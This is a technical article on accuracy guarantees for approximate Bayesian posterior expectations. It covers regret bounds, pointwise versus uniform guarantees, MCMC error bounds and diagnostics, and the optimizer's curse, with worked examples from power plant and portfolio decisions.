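# Pointwise and uniform accuracy guarantees for approximate posterior expectations

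## Choosing an action by an estimated posterior expectation

Bayesian decision theory is a method for choosing between actions whose results depend on an unknown quantity. The decision-maker expresses their knowledge of that quantity as a probability distribution, then picks the action with the highest average utility over that distribution. Outside textbook cases, nobody can compute this average exactly, so a computer approximates it, often by simulation. Statisticians understand the accuracy of such approximations well for a single average. The accuracy is harder to analyze when the computer approximates an average for each action and the decision-maker picks the action with the highest result.

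### The decision problem

Write θ for the unknown quantity, which may be a single number or a list of millions. A prior distribution p(θ) describes the decision-maker's beliefs about θ before any data come in, and an observation model p(D | θ) gives the probability of the data D for each possible value of θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior distribution p(θ | D), which is proportional to p(D | θ) p(θ). The decision-maker also has a set of actions A and a utility function u(a, θ), the value of taking action a when the unknown quantity equals θ. The posterior expectation of an action is its utility averaged over the posterior:

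U(a) = ∫ u(a, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The best action, a\*, is the one with the highest U. Much of the statistical literature minimizes expected losses instead. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so the results carry over.

*Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) gives the example of a nuclear power plant operator who has some measurements that bear on the plant's temperature θ and can either keep the plant running or shut it down. Running it above a critical temperature causes a meltdown, while shutting it down causes a moderate loss whatever the temperature. For illustration, suppose that running safely has utility 1, a meltdown 0 and a shutdown 0.99. Then U(shut down) is 0.99, and U(run) is the posterior probability that the temperature is not above the critical value. So the operator should keep the plant running only if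 the posterior probability of overheating is below 1%.

The operator can go wrong because the posterior itself is inaccurate, through a poor prior or a model that omits something such as a faulty sensor, or because the computation approximates the posterior poorly. Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, measure these two errors separately for predictions of new data. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The model's error is the distance between the true distribution and the exact posterior's predictions, and the computational error is the distance between those predictions and the approximate ones. For variational approximations (explained below), they prove that when the model is wrong, the computational error vanishes as data accumulate but the model's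 error does not. So with plenty of data and a bad model, more careful computation may improve the predictions very little. But the theorem covers only predictions in the limit of unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how well an approximation ranks a large set of actions with the data the operator actually has.

Accuracy guarantees for posterior expectations bound only the computational error, which is the difference between the computed expectations and their exact values under the given posterior. They do not cover errors in the model. If the plant's sensor is faulty and the model ignores this, even an exact computation will still give the operator a wrong probability of overheating.

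### Computing the estimates

The computational problem is as old as Bayesian inference. According to *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022), Thomas Bayes wanted the posterior probability that an unknown success rate lies between two limits. He had an exact formula for the posterior density but could evaluate the integral only in special cases. In most modern problems, the statistician has only a function proportional to the density. Adding up values on a grid works for one or two unknowns but soon becomes impractical as the number of unknowns grows. With ten grid points in each direction, twenty unknowns require 10²⁰ evaluations.

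Markov chain Monte Carlo runs a random walk through the possible values of θ. In its original form, the algorithm proposes a small random move at each step and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the posterior densities at the new and old points. The missing constant of proportionality cancels in this ratio. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and the estimate of U(a) is the average of u(a, θ) over the visited values, called draws.

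Importance sampling takes independent draws from another distribution q that is easy to sample. It weights each draw by the posterior density divided by the density of q, and estimates U(a) by the weighted average of the utilities. Draws therefore count for more in regions where q has lower density than the posterior.

Variational inference replaces the posterior p with another distribution q. The user picks a family of simple distributions, and an optimization algorithm searches it for the q with the smallest KL divergence KL(q‖p), an asymmetric measure, in units called nats, of how far q is from p. The user then estimates U(a) by the expectation under q.

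Martin and colleagues explain that statisticians conventionally call the simulation methods "exact" because their error shrinks like 1/√n in the number of draws n, and the user can in principle make n as large as they like. Methods such as variational inference are instead designed to compute a substitute for the expectation. But in an earlier and longer version of the same review, Martin, Frazier and Robert (2020) concede that a nominally exact method may have a non-negligible error even when n is very large.

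Whatever the method, it returns a number Û(a), the estimate, for each action a that someone asks about. Each such request is a query. The chosen action â is the action with the highest estimate:

â = argmax Û(a), over all a in A

When every estimate comes from one fixed set of draws, the procedure is called sample average approximation. Shapiro (2003), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*, points out that once the draws are made, the problem is an ordinary deterministic optimization problem, which standard software can often solve. In one of Shapiro's examples, an investor divides a sum of money among n assets, and the penalty for ending below a target is steeper than the reward for ending above it. Every possible division of the money is an action, so the investor has a continuum of queries to make, compared with the plant operator's two.

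### Regret and where it comes from

The regret of the chosen action is U(a\*) − U(â), the true posterior expectation of the best action minus that of the chosen one. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose judging approximate posteriors by this regret instead of by their general resemblance to the exact posterior. *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) builds a theory on the same idea and calls an approximation ε-adequate if an action that is optimal under the approximation has regret of at most ε under the exact posterior. By this standard, very different distributions can be equally good. In the power plant example, any approximation that puts the probability of overheating on the correct side of 1% has zero regret, even if it otherwise describes the temperature badly. This assessment applies only to that decision and may change with a different utility function.

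Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, reaches a similar position on practical grounds. Farquhar argues that the model, approximation, optimizer and dataset interact in such complicated ways that it is almost impossible to tell in advance which of two methods is more principled, and that expected utility on well-chosen tasks is a better test.

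A short derivation connects regret to the errors of the estimates. Add and subtract Û(a\*) and Û(â):

U(a\*) − U(â) = [U(a\*) − Û(a\*)] + [Û(a\*) − Û(â)] + [Û(â) − U(â)]

≤ [U(a\*) − Û(a\*)] + [Û(â) − U(â)] ≤ 2 · max |Û(a) − U(a)|, the maximum being over all a in A

The middle bracket, Û(a\*) − Û(â), is never positive because â has the highest estimate, so it can be dropped from the upper bound. (If the optimizer only gets within η of the highest estimate, the bound grows by η.) The other two brackets are the amount by which the computation underestimates the value of the best action and the amount by which it overestimates the value of the chosen one.

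Suppose the exact posterior probability of overheating is 3%, so that U(run) is 0.97 and the operator should shut down. If an approximation puts the probability at 0.5%, then Û(run) is 0.995, which exceeds the 0.99 for shutting down, and the operator keeps the plant running. The regret is 0.02. The estimate for shutting down has no error, since its utility does not depend on θ, and the estimate for running is 0.025 too high, so the bound is 0.025.

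The factor of two cannot be reduced in general. Suppose two actions are worth 0.60 and 0.50, and the computation undervalues the better one by 0.05 and overvalues the worse one by 0.05. Both estimates are then 0.55, and choosing the worse action loses 0.10, twice the largest error. An error that is the same for every action, however, causes no loss. If every estimate is too high by 0.3, the two brackets are −0.3 and +0.3 and cancel, while twice the largest error is 0.6. The last step of the derivation can therefore make the bound much larger than the actual loss, but the bound can be applied without knowing which action is best or which one the optimizer will pick.

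### Pointwise, uniform and average accuracy

A simulation gives different estimates each time it runs, so a guarantee about its error has to be a statement of probability. The probability is over the draws, with the data and the posterior held fixed. A pointwise guarantee with error ε and failure probability δ has this form:

for every a in A: P( |Û(a) − U(a)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

A uniform guarantee has this one:

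P( for every a in A: |Û(a) − U(a)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The pointwise and uniform guarantees differ only in whether "for every a in A" appears outside or inside the probability. In the pointwise guarantee it appears outside, so for any action fixed before the simulation, the estimate is accurate in at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs. The same bound holds for every other action, but estimates for different actions may fail in different runs. The uniform guarantee puts the phrase inside, which means that the estimates for all actions are accurate together in at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs.

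Pointwise and uniform guarantees can differ greatly. In an artificial example, a defective program estimates the values of twenty actions. In each run, it picks one action at random, gets its value wrong by 0.4, and gets the other nineteen exactly right. For any action named in advance, the estimate is exact in 95% of runs, so the program satisfies a pointwise guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05. But every run contains an error of 0.4, so for any ε below 0.4, the probability that all twenty estimates are within ε of their true values is zero.

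The distinction between pointwise and uniform guarantees matters for only one of the two brackets in the regret bound. The best action a\* is unknown, but it depends on the posterior and not on the draws, so a pointwise guarantee covers the error U(a\*) − Û(a\*). The chosen action â, however, is a function of the draws. A pointwise guarantee holds for an action that stays fixed while the draws vary, so substituting â into it is a mistake. A uniform guarantee allows the substitution because, in a run where every estimate is within ε, the estimate for â is too. The regret in that run is then at most 2ε.

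Takeno (2026), in *Towards Regret Guarantees for One-Step Lookahead Bayesian Optimization*, explicitly moves from a pointwise bound to a uniform one. The paper considers an algorithm that chooses which expensive experiment to run next by scoring each candidate with an average over posterior draws. Takeno first bounds the error of the score for one fixed candidate, then notes that the algorithm compares many candidates and so needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. In the theorem that follows, the maximum over candidates is inside the probability. This uniform guarantee requires more draws than the pointwise one, and how many more depends on the set of actions.

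A third measure of accuracy is the average error, which is the mean of |Û(a) − U(a)| when a is drawn from a reference distribution over actions, such as equal weights on everything in a catalogue. If every error is at most ε, so is the average, but the average can be at most ε even when some errors are larger. In the example with twenty actions, one estimate is off by 0.4 in every run, while the average error with equal weights is 0.4/20 = 0.02.

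### One query and 10,000 draws

For a single query the arithmetic is easy. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let Û(a) be the plain average of u(a, θ) over n independent draws from the posterior. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded independent quantities, then gives

P( |Û(a) − U(a)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is ln 40, or about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0136. With at least 95% probability, the estimate from 10,000 independent draws is therefore within about 0.0136 of the true posterior expectation. This bound does not depend on the shape of the posterior or the number of unknowns. If utilities range over an interval of width w instead, the bound becomes 0.0136w.

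Hoeffding's margin of 0.0136 is a worst-case figure and often pessimistic. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average of 10,000 draws has a standard error of at most 0.005, and the usual normal approximation gives a 95% margin of at most 0.0098. In the power plant example, when the probability of overheating is near 1%, the standard deviation of the utility of running is about 0.1 and the normal margin is only about 0.002. Hoeffding's margin is larger than the utility lost by shutting down, which is 0.01. As Shapiro notes, one more digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many draws, so reducing Hoeffding's margin to 0.00136 takes a million.

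The bound on the standard error also bounds the average error across actions. Each fixed action has an expected absolute error of at most 0.005, so the expected average error under any reference distribution fixed in advance is also at most 0.005. This holds for any number of actions, finite or infinite.

The ±0.0136 margin applies to an action specified before the draws were made, such as running the plant when the operator has decided beforehand to evaluate that action. It does not apply to a portfolio that an investor finds by using an optimizer to search all possible portfolios on the same 10,000 draws. The margin also assumes independent draws, but successive values of a Markov chain depend on one another.

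## What error bounds for Markov chain Monte Carlo promise

A run of Markov chain Monte Carlo produces a sequence θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … in which the distribution of each value depends only on the value before it. The user usually discards the first n₀ values, called the burn-in, and averages the utility over the next n:

Û(a) = (1/n) Σ u(a, θᵢ), summing over i = n₀+1, …, n₀+n

Hoeffding's inequality does not cover this average, because the draws are dependent and the early ones do not follow the posterior, since the chain starts at a point that the user picked. The error splits accordingly:

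Û(a) − U(a) = [E Û(a) − U(a)] + [Û(a) − E Û(a)]

Here E means the average over hypothetical repetitions of the whole run. The difference E Û(a) − U(a) is the bias from the starting point, and Û(a) − E Û(a) is the random fluctuation of a single run.

An artificial "sticky" chain makes both parts easy to calculate. At each step, it keeps its current value with probability λ and otherwise takes an independent draw from the posterior. Nobody would use it in practice, because it needs the independent draws that Markov chain Monte Carlo is meant to replace. With λ = 0.99, it stays at each value for 100 steps on average.

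### Bias from the starting point

After k steps, the sticky chain has taken at least one fresh draw with probability 1 − λᵏ, and from the first fresh draw onwards its value follows the posterior. The distribution of θₖ is therefore within total variation distance λᵏ of the posterior. Theorems about realistic chains often have the same form. Laitinen and Vihola (2024), in *An invitation to adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo convergence theory*, work with chains for which there are constants C and ρ < 1 such that, from any starting point, the distance to the posterior after k steps is at most Cρᵏ.

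They also give an equivalent definition of total variation distance as the largest difference between the expectations of a function under two distributions, over all functions whose values span an interval of width at most 1. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the expected utility at step k is therefore within Cρᵏ of U(a) for every action at once. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.99, an average over 10,000 steps without burn-in has a bias of at most 0.0099. Discarding the first 1,000 steps brings the bias below one millionth.

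*Explicit error bounds for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Rudolf, 2011) gives a formula for a sufficient burn-in. This burn-in grows only with the logarithm of the mismatch between the starting distribution and the posterior, so even a very bad start adds relatively few steps. For a chain that converges as fast as the sticky chain with λ = 0.99, the formula gives about 640 steps when the root-mean-square relative difference between the two densities is 10, and about 1,790 steps when it is a million.

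This result covers all bounded utilities together, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimates from a single run are uniformly accurate. The distance in the theorem is between the posterior and the distribution of θₖ over repeated runs, and the user has only one run. Suppose the chain starts with an exact draw from the posterior. The total variation distance is then zero at every step, and no action's estimate is biased. But if the user stops after one step, an action with utility 1 on half of the posterior and 0 on the other half gets an estimate of 0 or 1, when its true expected utility is 0.5.

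A longer run shrinks the fluctuation in the estimate for any given action, but the total variation distance between the empirical distribution of the draws and a continuous posterior is always 1, because the draws occupy a finite set of values that has posterior probability zero. Łatuszyński, Miasojedow and Niemiro (2011) point out in *Nonasymptotic bounds on the estimation error of MCMC algorithms* that rates of convergence to the posterior control only the bias and the burn-in time, and do not directly bound the error of an estimate.

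### Fluctuation from dependent draws

For long runs, a central limit theorem describes the fluctuation. Under suitable conditions on the chain and the utility, √n (Û(a) − U(a)) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

σ²(a) = Var(u(a, θ)) · [1 + 2 Σ rₜ(a)], summing over t = 1, 2, 3, …

where rₜ(a) is the correlation between the utilities of action a at two points of the run that are t steps apart, once the chain has reached the posterior. The factor in square brackets is the variance inflation, and n divided by it is the effective sample size for that query.

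The variance and the correlations both depend on the action, and so does the proof. Laitinen and Vihola fix one function of θ and build from it a second function, which sums the expected deviations from the mean over all future steps. For an ordinary chain, this splits the total error into a sum of increments that each have mean zero given the past, and a remainder that involves only the two ends of the run. After division by √n, the remainder becomes negligible and the sum of the increments converges to a normal distribution. A different utility requires a different second function and generally has a different limiting variance.

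In the sticky chain, values t steps apart have correlation λᵗ for every utility, so the variance inflation is (1+λ)/(1−λ). For λ = 0.99 this is 199, so 10,000 steps give about the same precision as 50 independent draws. The run contains about 100 distinct values, but it stays at some much longer than at others, and this unequal weighting roughly halves the effective sample size.

A central limit theorem gives no error margin for a finite run. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018) supply one in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*. For a general chain, let λ be the highest correlation that any function of the current value can have with any function of the next one. (In the sticky chain this equals the probability of staying put.) If the chain starts from the posterior, λ is below 1 and utilities lie between 0 and 1, then for any action fixed in advance

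P( |Û(a) − U(a)| ≤ √( (1+λ)/(1−λ) · ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

With λ = 0, this is Hoeffding's inequality for independent draws. With λ = 0.99, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.19, which is √199, or about 14, times the margin of 0.0136 for independent draws. Reducing it to 0.0136 would take 1.99 million steps. Fan and colleagues use the sticky chain to prove that no bound with a factor smaller than (1+λ)/(1−λ) holds for all chains with a given λ.

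Users cannot normally start a chain from the posterior, so Fan and colleagues extend the inequality to other starting distributions. If the starting density is never more than ten times the posterior density, the margin in this example becomes 0.24. A chain that starts at a single point does not satisfy this condition when θ is continuous. The utilities must also be bounded. Fan and colleagues describe a chain with a standard normal distribution for which no finite factor makes the inequality hold, because the chain can get stuck at an extreme value. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) relaxes the requirements on the chain, but the user still has to establish how fast the chain converges.

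### How tight a provable bound can be

Łatuszyński and colleagues prove a bound that allows unbounded utilities and arbitrary starting points:

√( E (Û(a) − U(a))² ) ≤ (σ(a)/√n) · (1 + C₀/n) + (C₁ + C₂)/n

The bound requires a condition that they consider verifiable for virtually all chains in Bayesian computation. There must be a region J with positive posterior probability and a fixed distribution such that, whenever the chain is in J, its next value is drawn from the fixed distribution with probability at least β > 0. Each such draw makes the chain's future independent of its past, which divides the run into independent blocks. The constants C₀, C₁ and C₂ depend on the lengths of these blocks, and C₁ and C₂ also depend on the utility.

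Calculating the constants requires a further condition on how strongly the chain drifts back towards J. The user has to find a function of θ whose expected value falls by a fixed proportion at every step taken outside J. Łatuszyński and colleagues concede that this may be prohibitively difficult for complicated models.

One test of the bound uses 50 observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and estimates the posterior expectation of the mean. After 10,000 steps, the actual root-mean-square error is 0.0103. The bound gives 0.0104 with the true constants, but 0.0275 with constants that the user could prove. Since the error shrinks like 1/√n, proving a given accuracy takes about seven times as many steps as reaching it. With only five observations, the provable value of σ(a) is 11.89 and the true value is 1.58, so proving a given accuracy takes about 57 times as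 many steps as reaching it. The inequality is therefore nearly exact for long runs, and most of the slack comes from the constants that the user can prove for the chain.

All of these bounds are pointwise, although Rudolf's notation could suggest otherwise. Rudolf bounds the largest expected squared error over a class of functions. The maximum is outside the expectation, so the theorem does not bound the errors of all the functions simultaneously in a single run. Bertail and Portier (2018), in *Rademacher complexity for Markov chains*, put the maximum inside the expectation for some Metropolis–Hastings chains, which loosens the bound by an amount that depends on the class.

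### Why some actions get much worse estimates

One run can estimate some actions precisely and others very poorly. Suppose θ has two independent coordinates, and the chain updates each of them in the sticky way, with λ = 0.5 for the first and λ = 0.999 for the second. The first coordinate changes at every other step on average. The second changes about ten times in 10,000 steps. Let g be a function of the first coordinate and h a function of the second, each equal to 0 or 1 with probability one half. The precision after 10,000 steps, from a start in the posterior, is then:

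| Utility of the action | Variance inflation | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 3 | 3,333 | 0.009 |
| h | 1,999 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9g + 0.1h | 27 | 366 | 0.02 |

Even a small dependence on the slow coordinate can make an estimate much less accurate. In the mixed utility, the term 0.1h contributes about 1% of the variance of the utility but nearly 90% of the variance of its estimate.

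For the chain as a whole, λ is the larger of the two values, 0.999. The inequality of Fan and colleagues then gives a margin of 0.61 for every action, which is almost useless for utilities between 0 and 1. If the user knows that a utility depends only on the first coordinate, they can apply the inequality to that coordinate alone and get a margin of 0.024. The general bound is therefore very loose for most actions in this example, but not for those whose utility varies along the chain's slowest direction. Rudolf proves that for reversible chains, under some further conditions, this slowest direction determines the largest limiting variance over all functions of a given size.

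An optimizer treats these estimates as equally reliable, even though their quality differs so much. If an action of the slow kind has a true value of 0.50 and one of the fast kind has a true value of 0.60, the slow one gets the higher estimate in roughly three out of ten runs.

Large differences also occur in real analyses. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) reports effective sample sizes from 1,589 to 201,186 for different parameters in a single analysis of clinical trials. Measured in posterior standard deviations, the standard error of the least precise estimate is about 11 times that of the most precise. The analysts had already switched to special sampling methods for the slowest parameters before they obtained these figures.

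### What R-hat and effective sample size check

Since users can seldom prove how fast their chain converges, they mostly rely on diagnostics computed from its output. The most common is R-hat. The user runs several chains from different starting points and picks a scalar quantity, such as one coordinate of θ. R-hat is roughly the standard deviation of that quantity over all chains pooled, divided by its typical standard deviation within a single chain. If the chains have settled in different places, the pooled standard deviation is larger than the typical within-chain one, and R-hat exceeds 1.

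The modern version also splits each chain in half to detect chains that are still drifting. In an example from *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), chains with mirrored trends have an R-hat of 1 without splitting and 1.56 with it. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) describes further failures. In one simulation, one of four chains had a third of the variance of the others, as if it had not explored the tails, yet the standard R-hat stayed well under 1.1. The paper's revised version replaces values with their ranks and repeats the calculation on distances from the median, which detects this problem.

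Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. They estimate the effective sample size from the correlations within chains and the differences between chains. They also propose a separate "tail" version for the 5% and 95% quantiles, because precision is often worse in the tails than in the centre.

These thresholds are first-level checks, and an analysis that passes them may still be too imprecise for a decision. With 400 effective draws, a utility with standard deviation 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. In the power plant example, when the probability of overheating is near 1%, the margin for the utility of running is about 0.01, as large as the loss from shutting down. That margin assumes 400 effective draws for the indicator of whether the temperature exceeds the critical value. Software typically reports diagnostics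 for the temperature itself, which can look better, so the operator should calculate u(run, θ) at every draw and apply the diagnostics to that sequence.

With many actions, each one needs its own check, and a summary over all of them can hide failures. *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression* (2026) applied similar thresholds to 430 fits of a model for the health effects of environmental mixtures. For one group of four parameters, the median diagnostics were acceptable, but in many fits at least one of the four failed.

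A more basic limitation is that the diagnostics use the same draws as the estimates. If all chains miss the same part of the posterior, they can agree perfectly. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves a strong version of this for samplers that propose each new value independently of the current one. In the high-dimensional cases it constructs, R-hat falls below any fixed threshold above 1 with high probability while the estimate is still wrong by more than a set amount. So although a high R-hat is good evidence of a problem, an R-hat near 1 is much weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate.

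### Guarantees that hold at every stopping time

Users often watch an estimate as the chain runs and stop when it looks precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a run length fixed in advance, and repeated checks make it more likely that at least one interval misses the true value. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each run length, that all contain the true value simultaneously with a stated probability.

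Ge and Liu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory*, construct such sequences for Markov chain averages. After n steps their interval is

Û(a) ± σ̂ · √( (nρ² + 1)/(n²ρ²) · ln( (nρ² + 1)/δ² ) )

where σ̂² estimates the limiting variance σ²(a) and ρ is a tuning constant that the user sets beforehand. At the run length for which ρ is optimal, a 95% sequence is about 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary interval. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately and after a sufficient initial period. It also requires that the chain contracts, meaning that two copies driven by the same random numbers move closer together on average, and that the utility changes gradually with θ. The utility of running the power plant jumps at the critical temperature, so it does not qualify.

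The probability guarantee for these sequences covers all run lengths at once, but still only one action at a time. Ge and Liu treat one scalar function of θ and leave several at once to future work. An investor can therefore use their intervals to decide when to stop simulating one portfolio, if its utility meets the conditions, but not to justify a portfolio chosen by searching over many.

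## How taking the maximum picks out overestimated actions

An investor who compares many portfolios and picks the one with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate its value, even if every estimate is unbiased. A portfolio can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its error in this run is large and positive, so choosing the highest estimate favours positive errors.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name and a short proof. They define the true value of an action as the expected utility that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power, so their result covers numerical errors. Suppose that E Û(a) = U(a) for every action, where E is again the average over repeated runs. Then

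Û(â) − U(â) ≥ Û(a\*) − U(a\*)

because â has the highest estimate and a\* has the highest true value. The best action a\* does not depend on the draws, so the right-hand side is zero on average. The left-hand side is the overestimate of the chosen action. It is therefore at least zero on average, and more than zero if any other action ever gets a higher estimate than a\*.

Researchers often ignore the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) reviewed 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two evaluated their policies with a method whose estimates the curse makes too optimistic. The errors in those papers come from limited data rather than limited computation, but the same inequality applies.

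### Growth with the number of actions

In the simplest case, all the actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The chosen action's estimate is then too high by 0.56σ on average with two actions, 0.85σ with three and 1.54σ with ten (Smith and Winkler's figures, reprinted in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*).

For larger N there is a convenient upper bound. Let e(a) be the error Û(a) − U(a). For any t > 0,

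exp(t · E[max e(a)]) ≤ E[exp(t · max e(a))] ≤ Σ E[exp(t · e(a))] = N · exp(t²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of N positive terms by their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max e(a)] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). For independent errors, E[max e(a)] approaches this value slowly from below as N grows.

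If the errors instead have a power-law tail, the largest error grows as a power of the number of actions, N. Suppose the probability that an error exceeds x falls like x^(−α), with α > 1. Then about N · x^(−α) of the N actions have an error above x. This number is about one when x = N^(1/α), so the largest error is of that order.

| Number of actions N | Normal errors: exact mean of the largest | √(2 ln N) | Power-law errors with α = 3: N^(1/3) |
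|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 5.26σ | 100 |

Going from a thousand actions to a million makes the overestimate 1.5 times as large with normal errors and ten times as large with these power-law errors. An average of utilities between 0 and 1 cannot have a power-law tail. But if utilities are unbounded and heavy-tailed, their average over a finite number of draws is heavy-tailed too. The central limit theorem may describe the middle of that average's distribution well, but a search over enough actions will reach the tail.

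With normal errors, the average overestimate of the chosen action grows slowly with the number of actions, but it can still exceed the margin for an action fixed in advance. With 10,000 independent draws and utilities between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.005, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.0136 that holds for each fixed action in at least 95% of runs. If a thousand equally good actions have independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.005, the estimate for the chosen action is too high by 0.016 on average. With a million actions, it is too high by 0.024 on average.

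Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites figures from a review of the subject. The average winning bid was $10.01 in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, and groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made a profit. These results fit the theory, which predicts that winners tend to overestimate and that the effect grows with the number of competitors. They don't test the formula, because bids also depend on strategy.

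### Correlated errors and real differences

Positively correlated errors produce a smaller overestimate. Suppose every pair of errors has positive correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a common part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part does not affect which action is chosen and averages zero, so the overestimate is √(1 − ρ) times as large as with independent errors. With ρ = 0.9, a million actions produce an overestimate of 1.54σ, the same as ten actions with independent errors. Negative correlation makes the overestimate larger.

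Evaluating all actions on the same draws can reduce the overestimate. *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization* shows that when the actions share a set of independent draws, their errors have the same correlations as their utilities. Two portfolios that differ by a few shares therefore have almost the same error. If the investor simulated each portfolio separately, the errors would be independent and the overestimate larger.

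Real differences between actions also reduce the overestimate, because the best action is chosen more often and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler calculated the average overestimate for three actions with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in their simulation made it appear to fall too fast as Δ grew. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives corrected averages of 0.85σ when Δ = 0, 0.54σ when Δ = σ and 0.21σ when Δ = 2σ. The original paper had 0.22σ and 0.05σ for the last two. At Δ = 2σ, the analyst picks the best action 92% of the time, but the overestimate is still about a fifth of a standard error.

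### Overestimation and regret

An overestimate of the chosen action need not mean a bad choice. If all actions are equally good, the overestimate is at its largest but the regret is zero. (Ben-Haim uses the word "regret" for the overestimate itself, which invites confusion.) Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two quantities by an identity:

[Û(â) − U(â)] − [Û(â) − U(a\*)] = U(a\*) − U(â)

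The first bracket is the overestimate of the chosen action's value, the second is the error in the estimated value of the optimum, and their difference is the regret.

For two actions that differ by Δ and have independent normal errors, all three have simple formulas. Let z = Δ/(√2 σ), and let φ and Φ be the density and the distribution function of a standard normal variable. The overestimate is √2 σ φ(z) on average, and the regret is Δ Φ(−z). In units of σ:

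| Gap Δ | Overestimate of the chosen action | Regret | Overestimate of the optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Regret is largest when the gap is about one standard error. Smaller gaps make mistakes cheap, and larger ones make them rare.

A correction can therefore improve the forecast without improving the decision. For example, subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves the choice unchanged. In their simulations of experiments with several treatments, Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected estimates gave the lowest regret, although other methods often gave better forecasts of the winner's performance.

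Overestimation does cause regret when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box has an almost exact label of 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels have random errors of up to 19 coins. In the commenter's simulation the highest label was 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have taken a box of 45 coins over a box of 50. Similarly, if a Markov chain estimates some actions with a standard error of 0.009 and others with one of 0.2, an optimizer will nearly always choose one of the noisier actions, given enough of them.

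The overestimate can also distort an earlier decision. Suppose an investor can pay a fee worth 0.01 in utility for access to a thousand new funds, all as good as the one they already own. With independent errors and a standard error of 0.005, the best of the new funds looks better by 0.016 on average, so the investor will usually pay the fee and lose 0.01. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes the same problem in decision trees, where an analyst estimates the value of the best option at each branch and then averages these estimates to value the whole tree. The tree's value comes out too high, even though the choice at each branch may be sensible.

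### The optimum of a sample average problem

The highest estimate is also biased as an estimate of the best attainable value, U(a\*). Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, prove this for sample average approximation. They minimize costs, but in terms of utilities the theorem reads

E[ max Û(a) ] ≥ max E[ Û(a) ] = U(a\*)

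In every run, the highest estimate is at least Û(a\*), and Û(a\*) averages U(a\*) over runs, so the highest estimate averages at least U(a\*). Mak and colleagues attribute this bias to "inside information", since the optimizer adapts the action to the draws in hand instead of to everything that could happen. With a single draw, it picks the best action for that one value of θ, as if θ were known.

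The proof requires only unbiased estimates, so it also covers a Markov chain whose first state is drawn from the posterior. It does not apply if the chain's starting point biases the estimates, because that bias could outweigh the optimism from taking the maximum.

The second theorem of Mak and colleagues shows that the bias never grows when the user adds independent draws. Write Ûₙ for the average over n draws. The average over n + 1 draws equals the mean of the n + 1 averages that leave out one draw each. The maximum of a mean is at most the mean of the maxima, and each average that leaves out one draw has the same distribution as Ûₙ. Hence

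E[ max Ûₙ₊₁(a) ] ≤ E[ max Ûₙ(a) ]

Kleywegt and Shapiro credit this result to Mak and colleagues and to Norkin, Pflug and Ruszczynski (1996). The latter paper, *A Branch and Bound Method for Stochastic Global Optimization*, uses random bounds on the optimal value to decide which parts of a large action set to discard. The argument requires interchangeable draws, so it does not apply to successive values of a Markov chain.

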